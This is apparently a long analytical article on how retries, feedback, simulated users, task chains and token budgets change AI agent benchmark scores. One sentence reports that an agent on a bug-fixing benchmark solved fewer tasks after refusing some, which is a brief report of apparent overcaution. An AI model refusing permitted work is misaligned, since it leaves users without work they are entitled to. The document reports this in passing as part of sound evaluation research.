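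Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. In "single-pass" mode, the agent moves on to the next subtask whatever its score. In "gated" mode, an agent that scores below 0.7 tries again, up to three submissions in total. Shaked and Nagisetty chose 0.7 as a compromise, because a gate at 1 would reject a list with one extra gene, while a gate at 0.5 or below would accept answers that are mostly wrong. Before a retry, the agent learns only that it scored below the threshold and should review its approach. If all three submissions fail, the session continues from the files of the best one.

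Depending on the model and harness, 15% to 24% of subtasks passed the gate on the first submission, and 22% to 34% passed within three submissions. Only about a tenth of the subtasks that failed at first therefore passed after one or two retries, and the first retry helped more than the second.

Average scores rose by 0.09 to 0.13 from single-pass to gated mode. Opus 5 in OpenCode scored highest in both, with 0.57 in single-pass mode and 0.67 in gated mode. The averages count only the best submission on each subtask and, unlike the pass rates, include 177 multiple-choice subtasks on which agents tended to guess one option after another. Because of this guessing, Shaked and Nagisetty treat the gains as an upper bound on how much feedback helps agents recover, and propose comparing them with retries that give no feedback.

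The agents' mistakes help explain why so few retries succeeded. Agents most often returned far too many or too few results, for example because they replaced the cutoff in the instructions with one of their own. Such an analysis runs without an error and produces a plausible list. An agent that learns only that its score is too low can't tell whether to change the cutoff, the statistical method or the choice of data.

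Scores also fell as sessions went on. Every combination scored 0.06 to 0.12 lower on the second subtask than on the first, and scores on later subtasks stayed below the first subtask's in all but one case. Every combination also scored lower on subtasks that built on earlier answers than on those that didn't.

The cause may be inherited errors, or the later steps of an analysis may simply be harder. Some subtasks also depend less on earlier ones than they seem to. In the kidney task, the second subtask names the four genes to trace, so an agent can answer it correctly even if its first list was wrong.

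*EvoCode-Bench* comes closer to separating these explanations. It tests 13 coding agents on 227 rounds of work, both in the workspace that the agent built in earlier rounds and in one where a reference solution has completed those rounds. Each round is equally difficult in both cases. However, the main score for continuous work counts a success in any of four runs, while the comparison score uses only one run. The extra runs could hide some of the damage from inherited errors.

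### Different failures enter the retries

*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on streams of office, programming and data tasks. An agent could make up to three submissions per task, and after a failure it received feedback on that task but did not see the reference solution. The next table covers two models and 975 task runs per harness. The last column gives the share of initially failed tasks that passed on a later submission.

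| Model and harness | Passed at first submission | At second | At third | First failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | | | | |
| Hermes | 54.2% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Prime Agent | 57.7% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | 59.6% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 18% |
| OpenCode | 64.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 62.9% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 31% |
| **GLM-5.3** | | | | |
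| Hermes | 68.8% | 6.9% | 1.1% | 26% |
| Prime Agent | 62.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 11% |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | 68.1% | 4.9% | 2.7% | 24% |
| OpenCode | 67.4% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 19% |
| ZCode | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 18% |

Retries added 6.7 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 6.0 for GLM-5.3. Of the runs that submitted a second time, 25% eventually passed for DeepSeek and 28% for GLM. But about a third of the runs that failed at first never submitted again, because they ended early or ran out of their work budget. Prime Agent left its remaining submissions unused especially often, which helps explain its low repair rates.

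DeepSeek Harness gained 11.5 points from retries and OpenCode gained 4.9. Chen and colleagues warn against using such gains to rank how well harnesses use feedback, because each harness starts the retries with a different set of failed tasks and may do a different amount of work on each submission.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks where careless mistakes are likely and ten that the model cannot solve. One harness prevents the mistakes, fails only the ten impossible tasks and gains nothing from retries. Another fails all twenty at first, then corrects the ten careless mistakes after feedback. Both end up solving the same tasks, but the second has repaired half its failures and the first none. ZCode may be a real example of the first kind. It gained less from retries than most of the other harnesses used with GLM-5.3, but it had the most successes both at the first submission and overall.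 A fairer test would give every harness the same failed drafts, feedback and budget.

In the run records, more submissions helped little while the agent's own test kept passing, and an agent could repeat one mistake in all three. In one task, the agent in OpenCode wrote a script that worked only with a temporary command-line setting. It kept testing with that setting, but the evaluator ran the script without it. In another, the agent in Hermes joined a folder name to a file name without a slash, so a log meant for the folder "logs" went into a file called "logstask_func.log". Its own test hid the fault by using a folder name that already ended in a slash.

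### A simulated user who lists the faults

*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user to give feedback. Its 32 scenarios contain 138 tasks in rising order of difficulty. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku and adds features in five stages. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average. A task passes if it earns at least 60% of the available score. Otherwise Claude Sonnet 4, playing the user, lists the criteria the work failed to meet and explains why. Human experts rated this feedback 4.69 out of 5 for consistency with feedback written by other experts.

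The published success rates are all multiples of 1/32, so they appear to count whole scenarios. The table converts them to numbers of scenarios.

| Model | Passed within one round | Passed within two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 12 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2 | 8 |
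| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 3 |

Relative gains are misleading here. Kimi's success rate rose by 300% and GPT-5.2's by 89%, but GPT-5.2 gained eight successes and Kimi gained six. GPT-5.2 is easier to compare with Gemini, which also started with nine successes but gained only three. With so few scenarios, chance could explain some of that difference, and the two models may have initially failed different scenarios.

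Li and colleagues call the two results Pass@1 and Pass@2, but Pass@2 measures retries within a run, not two separate runs. Their definition of Pass@1 is also unclear. They describe it as success with "up to 1 feedback round", which could include a correction, but they count attempts from one, so it may mean only the first attempt. If Pass@1 does include a correction, the table shows only what a second round of feedback adds, and the full benefit of feedback could be larger.

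On ten of the same benchmark's scenarios, with a simulated user to reply, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.3 with Anthropic's agent software and 50.8 with the benchmark's own harness. METR, by contrast, found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop. METR's tasks were unattended, which may have put commercial harnesses at a disadvantage, and the benchmark's result is consistent with that explanation. But GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points with OpenAI's software, and ten scenarios are too few to be conclusive.

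### Why the gains differ

The four benchmarks are scored differently, so the share of first failures that agents later repaired is the easiest figure to compare. This share is approximate, especially for AgencyBench, where it depends on the assumption that the first round involved no correction.

| Benchmark | What the agent learns after a failure | First failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| StaminaBench, GLM-5 in OpenCode | Each failed test and the expected reply | about 90% |
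| StaminaBench, GLM-5 in OpenCode | Only that something failed | about 50% |
| EvoLink-Bench | Feedback on the task's faults | 17–19% |
| AgencyBench | Unmet criteria, with reasons | about 14% |
| OmicsBench | Only that the score was too low | about 10% |

The gap between the first two rows comes from how detailed the feedback was, because the model, harness and scenarios were the same. Detail doesn't explain the other results. Agents in OmicsBench were told about as little as those in the second row but repaired far fewer failures, and agents in AgencyBench did not repair a high share of failures even with a simulated user's explanations. Weaker models don't explain these results either, since OmicsBench tested some much newer models.

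The strictness of the check probably matters a great deal. In StaminaBench, one failed test out of more than a hundred is enough to fail a user turn, which means many failures are near misses that a small correction can fix. A gate at 0.7 or 60% lets near misses through, so the answers left to retry are further from correct. The comparison of harnesses has the same selection problem, but here the evaluator's threshold determines which failures are retried. Shaked and Nagisetty could test this by raising their gate to 1 and checking whether agents repair a larger share of the failures.

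The effect of retries also depends on the kind of work, as it did for repeated submissions. An agent can test a server by sending it a request, but it has no comparable way to test a list of genes.

Retries can help more when an early error would otherwise end the session. In StaminaBench, an unrepaired failure does this, so each repair also gives the agent a chance to attempt the later user turns. This effect is much larger when most repairs succeed. If GLM-5 had repaired only a tenth of its failures, as agents did in OmicsBench, its average session would have grown from 4.5 user turns to about 5.1. The long sessions therefore depended on both the high repair rate and the rule that an unrepaired failure ends the session.

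The evidence that inherited errors harm later work is weaker. Chen and colleagues compared agents that kept their files and context from earlier tasks with agents that lost them before every task. On tasks that mainly test the use of facts and rules, keeping the files and context raised the average score in all 15 comparisons, which is unsurprising because some of those tasks rely on rules the agent learned earlier. On tasks that mainly test programming and data work, it helped in nine of 15 comparisons, and the largest loss was under 4 points. Earlier mistakes evidently did little harm there, but most of those tasks didn't depend on earlier results.

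Where the steps do depend on one another, a good start may help more than later corrections. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) sets long programming tasks on the command line and scores each step. Every agent, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, passed fewer than 20% of the tasks, and most failures came in the early stages. Letting agents correct themselves from error messages improved the results, but giving them a human-written plan or letting them work with a person helped more.

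## Conversations in which the user reveals or changes the task

In the retries described so far, each message told the agent about a fault in its work. But people who use coding assistants often open with a vague request and add requirements after they see what the agent produced. Each message then contains part of the task, and an agent that has already started building must change its work to fit. Agents usually do worse this way than when they get complete instructions at the start.

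### A maths problem in five messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) splits each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one message at a time. One instruction is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, then give the rate at which he makes snowballs, the number he wants and the rate at which they melt. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably answer three hours, but the correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

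The experiment tested 15 models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in May 2025. Each model worked on every instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original text, one message listing all the pieces as bullet points, and the conversation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Original text | All pieces in one list | One piece per message |
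|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Write commands for other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve a maths problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarise about 20 documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 95% as high with the list as with the original text, and 61% as high in conversation. The list contains the same pieces as the conversation, so the rewording can explain only a small part of the loss. The rest comes from spreading the pieces over several messages.

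This loss is more striking because the scoring rule favored the models. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the software scored every complete answer a model gave and ended the conversation at the first correct one. The model could therefore submit several answers and could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. A similar rule raised scores on every benchmark in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, but here the models still did much worse than with a single message.

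The models' performance also varied more. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's best conversations (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th percentile). Scores in the best conversations were 16% lower on average than with the original text, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model that failed in one conversation could often succeed in another with the same user and the same facts.

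### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

The models often offered a full solution before they had enough information, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on these early solutions when the missing facts arrived. Two smaller experiments, both with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, help separate this from other possible causes.

Laban and colleagues varied the number of messages by splitting 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both models became much less reliable with just two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. The drop in reliability therefore came from starting with an incomplete request and hardly depended on the number of messages that followed.

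In the other experiment, the user ended the conversation with a message that repeated all the pieces of the instructions. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6 and GPT-4o-mini's from 50.4 to 66.5, but the models scored 90.9 and 84.4 when given the same list with no earlier conversation. Repeating the instructions therefore recovered only about half of the loss. The latest message contained the full instructions in both conditions, so the remaining gaps of 14 and 18 points must come from the earlier conversation, most likely from the model's own premature answers. A user would probably get a better result by copying the collected requirements into a new conversation than by repeating them in the old one.

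Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *FOUND IN CONVERSATION*, tested whether training could remove the problem in five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They first trained each model on conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for a missing detail, until it has everything it needs. They then trained the model's final answer in a conversation to match the answer it would have given to the complete list.

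The full method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on maths problems in conversation from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% the model scored with the complete list before training. Training the model only to wait raised accuracy to 55.6%, so premature answers explain part of the loss, but the model also had to learn to combine facts from several messages. Across the five models, the full method closed 75% to 100% of the gap. The conversations still averaged just over five user turns, so the gain didn't come from shortening them.

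Chen and colleagues conclude that the models already had the necessary ability but failed to use it in conversation. The evidence is good for school maths, and the trained models also improved on database queries and software commands after a little extra training. Prompts that told untrained models to wait for all the information helped little or made things worse. Evaluators therefore can't expect a better prompt to fix a low score in conversation, at least for models of this size.

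### Coding agents and a demanding user

These models wrote short answers without tools. *SWE-INTERACT*, which the AI data company Scale AI published on 29 June 2026, shows that much stronger models working as coding agents still score much lower when the request is vague, even though they can inspect the existing program, propose a plan and test their work. It uses 75 tasks, 25 from each of three coding benchmarks, and scores the final code with the original tests.

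One task involves a networking library called kcp-go. The simulated user asks for a way to carry several independent data streams over one connection, and wants to see a plan first. The user approves the plan but asks that the function that sets up a session also return an error value. After the agent writes a first version, the user specifies the configuration settings, then six traffic counters, then the exact form of the function that opens a stream. Finally, the user points out that a method for reading a stream's number is missing. The agent revises and commits its code after each message.

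The next table compares these conversations with ordinary single runs. Each agent ran in its maker's own harness where possible, and Gemini ran in OpenCode.

| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved in conversation | Cost per run, full instructions | Cost per run, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 | $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 | $9.84 |
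| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 | $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not given | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96 | $6.10 |

Each agent had two conversations per task, one with Claude Opus 4.7 as the user and one with GPT-5.5, but only one run with full instructions, because of the cost. With a single run on 75 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's score with full instructions is wide, at about 37% to 59%. Its interval for conversations is 18.5% to 32.1%. The two don't overlap, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The result for Opus 4.8 is similar, but Sonnet's fall of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

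### Missing facts, longer sessions or the simulator

One possible cause of the fall is that the agent did not always receive every requirement. Kimi usually submitted after the user's first correction, before the user could reveal the rest. In other runs the simulator left something out. Scale AI's team had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failures, allowing more than one label for each. About 12% of the labels were for a requirement that the simulator never mentioned, which is a fault in the test rather than the agent. If 12% of GPT-5.5's failed conversations would otherwise have succeeded, its score would rise by about 9 points, well short of the 23 it lost. This estimate is rough because some of those runs had other faults.

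Most failures had a different cause, with technical bugs and forgotten requirements each receiving about a third of the labels. A separate measure supports this finding. The team divided each task into smaller goals and had Sonnet 4.6 judge how many of them the code addressed. By the end, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% on average, yet they solved only about a fifth to a quarter of the tasks, since code can address a goal and still fail its tests.

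Longer conversations don't seem to be harmful in themselves. When GPT-5.5 played the user, it revealed requirements in smaller portions than Opus 4.7 did. With the GPT-5.5 user, agent GPT-5.5 averaged 12.9 exchanges instead of 7.0, but its score hardly changed (24.0% and 25.3%). Opus 4.8 averaged 11.8 exchanges instead of 6.9 and scored 30.7% instead of 22.7%. Scale AI's team thinks the GPT-5.5 user improved the results by inspecting the code more carefully, though only two of the five agents scored higher with it. As in the experiment with two to eight pieces, the number of messages explains little of the difference in scores.

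Slow disclosure of the requirements may account for only a few points of the drop in scores. The team also tested a "neutral" user that provides requirements when asked. In the kcp-go task, this user gave the full specification in its opening message, added one small note and then approved the code. The five models averaged 35% with the original instructions, 23% with the neutral user and 19% with the demanding user played by Opus 4.7, so most of the drop occurred even when the user gave out the requirements freely.

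Several differences between the original test and both kinds of conversation could explain the larger part of the fall. A simulator has to put the instructions into its own words and may lose a detail that the tests check. The agent also has to write a plan, call a tool to speak to the user and commit each version of its work. Even the neutral user exchanged almost four messages with most agents, so some requirements still arrived late. *SWE-INTERACT* has no equivalent of the bullet-point list in the 2025 experiment. An evaluator could create one by collecting everything the simulator said in a finished conversation and giving it to a new agent in one message. A score of 50% would mean that the conversation caused the fall, while a score of 25% would mean that the simulator's wording did.

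### A curve that can only rise

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) appears to give the opposite result, because its scores rise steeply as the conversation goes on. The paper tested eleven agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks. Fifty tasks contain one bug report and allow five user turns. The other 22 contain two linked reports and allow eight turns.

The simulated user begins by describing the symptom. Suppose a program exports dates one day early because it converts the time zone twice. The user may say that exported dates are a day early, or only that the export looks off. It may also guess the cause correctly, or wrongly insist that the time zone is fine and the template is at fault. After each reply from the agent, the software runs the tests, and the simulated user bases its next message on the results. The conversation ends when every test passes or the user turns run out.

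The main measure is the percentage of tasks an agent solves within a given number of user turns. The table shows it for the four leading agents.

| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 0.593 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 58.3 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 0.569 |
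| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 0.561 |

The discounted score in the last column rewards agents that need fewer user turns. For a solved task it is

score = (K + 1 − k) / K

where K is the number of user turns allowed and k is the number used, and an unsolved task scores zero. With five turns allowed, a solution on the first scores 1, on the third 0.6 and on the fifth 0.2. A user turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half, so an agent loses less by asking a question than by submitting a wrong fix.

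The share of solved tasks can't fall from one column to the next, because a conversation ends once its task is solved. Part of the early rise also comes from the design. In the 22 tasks with two reports, the user raises the second problem only after the agent has fixed the first. An agent could hardly complete these tasks in one user turn, so the practical maximum in the first column is 50 of the 72 tasks, or 69%.

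*SWE-INTERACT* compares an agent's performance at the end of a conversation with its performance when it has full instructions from the start, whereas *UserSWE* compares it with performance after the first user turn, when the agent has only the opening message. Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks with full instructions, 10% after the opening message and 25% by the end of the conversation. *SWE-INTERACT* would report a fall from 50% to 25%, and *UserSWE* a rise from 10% to 25%.

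The users and the scoring also differ. *UserSWE* bases the user's messages on test results, so later user turns work partly like retries with diagnostic feedback. The simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* can read the code but never sees the tests or runs the program. *UserSWE* scores details that the user didn't specify more leniently. In one task, an agent wrote a correct function for estimating battery charge but named it differently than the developer's fix did. The evaluators changed the test to use the agent's name for the function, and the agent passed. *SWE-INTERACT* keeps the original tests, so its user has to tell the agent the exact names the tests require.

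Wu and colleagues also gave the four highest-scoring agents 42 other tasks with full instructions. Fable 5.1 solved 78.6% of them, Opus 5 64.3%, GPT-6 Astra 61.9% and Grok 4.6 59.5%. The agents weren't tested on the original 72 tasks with full instructions. Three of the four scored higher at the end of a conversation, but this doesn't show that the conversation helped, because the tasks and scoring were different.

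### Fast starters and strong finishers

The ranking on *UserSWE* changes with the number of user turns, just as the ranking in scientific design changed with the number of simulator readings. Fable 5.1 leads after one turn, Opus 5 leads from the second to the sixth, and GPT-6 Astra ties for the lead on the seventh and takes it on the eighth.

The final order is weak evidence, because GPT-6 Astra solved 59 tasks, Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 solved 58 each, and Fable 5.1 solved 55 after refusing some. The amount each agent gained is more informative. As the user said more, GPT-6 Astra went from 9 solved tasks to 59, while Fable 5.1 went from 23 to 55. Fable 5.1's early lead may depend partly on a clear first message. When Wu and colleagues split the 72 tasks into those with precise and vague opening messages, Fable 5.1 scored 0.268 higher on the precise ones, the largest gap of any agent. A company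 whose developers rarely reply to the agent should care most about the first column, whereas a developer who works alongside it might prefer the agent with the highest discounted score.

### Complete tasks, one at a time

In both coding benchmarks, the conversation changes what information the agent has and when it gets it. Giving the agent several complete tasks, either all together or one after another, is a cleaner way to test the effect of extra user turns. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, June 2026) did this with tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, where the agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. It joined tasks from OSWorld, an existing benchmark, into 347 chains of two to four tasks.

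In one condition, a single prompt contained every task in the chain. In the other, the agent received the same tasks one at a time, in the same order, and the desktop kept its state between tasks. Both conditions allowed 75 steps per task. A chain counted as complete only if every task in it succeeded.

| Model | Chains completed, one prompt | Chains completed, one at a time | Tasks completed, one prompt | Tasks completed, one at a time |
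|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

Every model completed more individual tasks when it received them one at a time, and the first three also completed significantly more chains. GPT-5.5's rate of completed chains doubled, although its success rate on individual tasks rose by only 14 points, from 49% to 63%. As in the fifty-step example, small gains per task compound over a chain. If tasks succeed independently, these two rates would give about 14% and 27% of chains completed, averaged over lengths two, three and four, which is close to the measured results.

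The comparison is cleaner because no language model plays the user. The task instructions are identical in both conditions, and each message contains everything the agent needs for its current task, so neither an omitted requirement nor a simulator's wording can explain the difference. The result also fits the 2025 finding that extra messages do little harm unless they deliver facts the model needed earlier. Laban and colleagues had warned that tests made of self-contained requests overestimate how well models handle conversation. *ChainWorld* does not contradict this, since its agents never had to revise an assumption about what the user wanted.

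Two other differences probably have opposite effects on the score. With a single prompt, the agent can save steps on an easy task and use them on a hard one, which should help it. But the software scores all the tasks at the end, so a later action can spoil an earlier success. When tasks arrive one at a time, the software scores each one immediately, so later damage doesn't count. An evaluator could remove this second difference by rechecking every task at the end of the chain. Siu and colleagues also made only one run per chain in each condition.

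The two conditions led to different kinds of failure. Siu and colleagues had a language model classify 320 failed runs. When all the tasks came in one prompt, 72% of failures were near misses, such as a file with a wrong value or format, compared with 47% when the tasks came one at a time. Agents that took at most one action on a later task before declaring it done accounted for 15% of failures when tasks came one at a time, but 1% with a single prompt. These agents may have treated the first task as the whole job and the next message as a formality. Giving tasks one at a time raises the average but introduces a failure that a single-run evaluation would almost never reveal.

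### Successive requests for one program

Desktop tasks in a chain are mostly independent of one another, but a programmer's requests build on the same code. Orlanski and colleagues designed SlopCodeBench to measure how coding agents degrade over a series of such requests, and EvoCode-Bench and StaminaBench also test agents on code they wrote earlier. In SlopCodeBench and EvoCode-Bench, the requests follow a fixed script, so the agent's work doesn't affect later requests. This removes the simulated user as a source of variation but makes the tests less realistic.

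A fixed script also lets researchers test whether an agent's own earlier code is the problem. EvoCode-Bench does this with its reference workspace, but the unequal numbers of runs make the comparison less clear.

*SWE-INTERACT* provides indirect evidence about shorter sessions, with about seven user messages each. Regressions, where a new requirement led the agent to break something that had worked, can account for only about 7% of the failure labels, since the other four causes make up the rest. Agents more often forgot an old requirement or made a technical mistake. Scale AI also found that the strongest models produced cleaner code as they revised it, while weaker models reworked their code more. Regressions may be more common in a program that has been through a hundred changes, because every change leaves more code that the next one could break.

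### How well simulated users stand in for people

All scores from *SWE-INTERACT* and *UserSWE* depend on how well a language model imitates a human user. Both teams based their simulators on records of real work. Scale AI's team modelled its user on the "Expert Nitpicker", the most common type of user in a collection of recorded coding sessions, who writes short, casual messages and cares about exact details. Wu and colleagues analysed 20,859 sessions from a commercial coding assistant and measured how often developers are vague or precise and suggest a cause. Of the sessions that changed code, about 53% opened with a clear symptom and no suggested cause. Only 19% opened with both a clear symptom and a correct idea of the cause, and fewer than 1% stayed clear and correct for five user turns on the same problem.

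To measure this effect, they ran four agents on the 50 single-report tasks with two kinds of user. One was always clear and correct, and the other changed from message to message as real developers do. GPT-6 Astra's discounted score was 0.656 with the ideal user and 0.580 with the changeable one. That drop is equivalent to finishing 19 of the 50 tasks one user turn later. With the changeable user, Opus 5's score fell by only 0.020 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's by 0.066, while Kimi K3's rose by 0.042. Testing with an ideal user can therefore overstate some agents' performance more than others', though with 50 tasks some of these differences may be chance.

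Comparing precise and vague openings shows how unstable such estimates are. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.088 lower on tasks with precise openings than on those with vague ones, although it had done better with the ideal user. The two groups contain different tasks, so the effect of the user's style can't be separated from that of the bug's difficulty.

The model that plays the user also affects scores. Opus 4.8's score on *SWE-INTERACT* differed by 8 points between the two models used for this role. In *UserSWE*, one model writes each verdict and the user's next message, and a model from another company checks them. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62% of these decisions when it was the checker, and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25%. Most of the objections concerned problems serious enough to affect the score or the next message. The check probably removes many errors, but two models that disagree this often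 could simulate quite different users if either worked alone. Both models are also among the eleven that the benchmark ranks.

It is unclear whether simulated users make agents look better or worse than they are. Laban and colleagues argue that their figures probably underestimate the loss in performance in real conversations, because their simulated user stays on the subject and always provides enough information in the end. *SWE-INTERACT* also cites warnings from researchers that simulated users are often too cooperative and inflate agents' success. But a simulated user can also be less helpful than a person. In the snowball problem, it can only offer the next fact, whereas a person who saw the answer "three hours" might immediately object that the snowballs are melting. The simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* cannot run the program, notice a crash or correct a line of code, as a developer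 could.

A test with real people could settle the question, and METR has tried out a suitable design. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both models worked with a person, so this figure doesn't show how much the person contributed. But an evaluator could repeat the task with simulated researchers and see whether Fable 5 has a similar advantage. If its lead were much larger or smaller, the simulator would be a poor guide to which model helps people more, however realistic its messages looked.

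## One long run or several short ones: how the token budget sets the score

Extra submissions and user turns can give an agent feedback or missing facts, but they also let it read and write more text. In *SWE-INTERACT*, for example, a conversation with GPT-5.5 cost about three and a half times as much as a single run with full instructions. A comparison of two protocols is therefore fair only if both have the same total budget.

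*FC-SWE* (2026), a study of training methods for coding agents, reports both scores and token use. Its base model solved 27.9% of tasks with one submission each, using an estimated 2.36 million tokens per task. With up to 11 submissions, ending at the first success, it solved 61.1% and used 14.51 million tokens per task. Each further submission used about 2.4 million tokens, as many as the first. The agent received both repeated verdicts on its work and about six times as many tokens, so we can't tell from these two scores alone which of them helped. A single run with 14.5 million tokens would be a fairer baseline.

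Token use also matters when evaluators compare models. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning solved 38.9% of tasks with one submission and 1.96 million tokens. The base model needed three submissions, using 5.59 million tokens, to beat that score.

### Three ways to spend ten million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues compare budgets with a cumulative success curve. For each run, they note how many tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a right answer. The height of the curve at t tokens is

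S(t) = runs with a right answer within t tokens / all runs

One set of long runs gives an estimated score for every smaller budget. The estimate assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have worked in the same way, which may be wrong if the agent is told its limit and shortens its work to fit. The curve of score against budget can never fall, because a right answer still counts even if the agent later replaces it. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with more tokens.

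An evaluator can spend a budget serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several shorter runs. If k runs share B tokens equally, the chance that at least one of them solves a given task is

1 − (1 − S(B/k))^k

where S is the curve for that task. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark depend on a lucky idea. A run has a 30% chance of finding the idea in its first million tokens, and no chance after that. The other half require a lot of building. No run can finish these tasks in under 5 million tokens, but 80% of runs finish at that point. The table shows the chance of at least one success for three ways of using 10 million tokens.

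| Use of the budget | Tasks that need an idea | Tasks that need building | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10 million | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Two runs of 5 million | 51% | 96% | 74% |
| Ten runs of 1 million | 97% | 0% | 49% |

Ten runs do worst here because none is long enough to finish the building. With 50 million tokens in total, each of the ten would have the 5 million it needs, and the average would rise to 99%, while a single run would stay at 55%. The best split therefore depends on the total budget as well as on the tasks.

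An agent usually rereads its whole conversation at every step, so one long run gets fewer steps from a token budget than several short runs sharing the same budget. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) logged 1,300 long coding runs in *SWE-Marathon*, and text written by the models made up only about 0.5% of the tokens. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, a run of 100 steps uses about 5 million tokens. Ten runs that share the same 5 million get about 31 steps each, or 310 in total. Less rereading therefore gives parallel runs an advantage unrelated to their fresh starts. Summarising the conversation, as many harnesses do, reduces this advantage.

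### One run against ten

McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison using the ten runs per model and task from their experiment on repeated submissions, pooling runs with and without feedback. They cut each run off at a tenth of the total budget and counted a task as solved if any of the ten had produced a correct answer by then. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs become better |
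|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The two benchmarks with large gains are those where agents have no tools and just write an answer. A short run is already a complete attempt on these, so adding runs soon helps more than lengthening one. On the other three, the agent has to explore a program or do calculations before it can answer, and ten short runs start to outscore one long run only near the largest budgets tested.

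On FrontierMath, using ten times as many tokens raised the score by nearly the same amount whether they went into one longer run or into more runs. A single run scored an estimated 51% with 1 million tokens and 11.7 points more with 10 million. Making ten runs of 1 million tokens each raised the score to 65.3%, a gain of about 14 points. The difference between the two gains amounts to only two of the 72 combinations of model and problem.

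The gain from ten short runs on Humanity's Last Exam is real, but probably smaller than the measured 19 points. The single-run figure averages runs with and without correctness feedback, whereas the group of ten always includes five runs with feedback. One full-length run with feedback solved 49.5% of the questions, and ten short runs beat that by 11 points. Grading errors can't explain much of the gain, because the grader almost never accepted a wrong answer.

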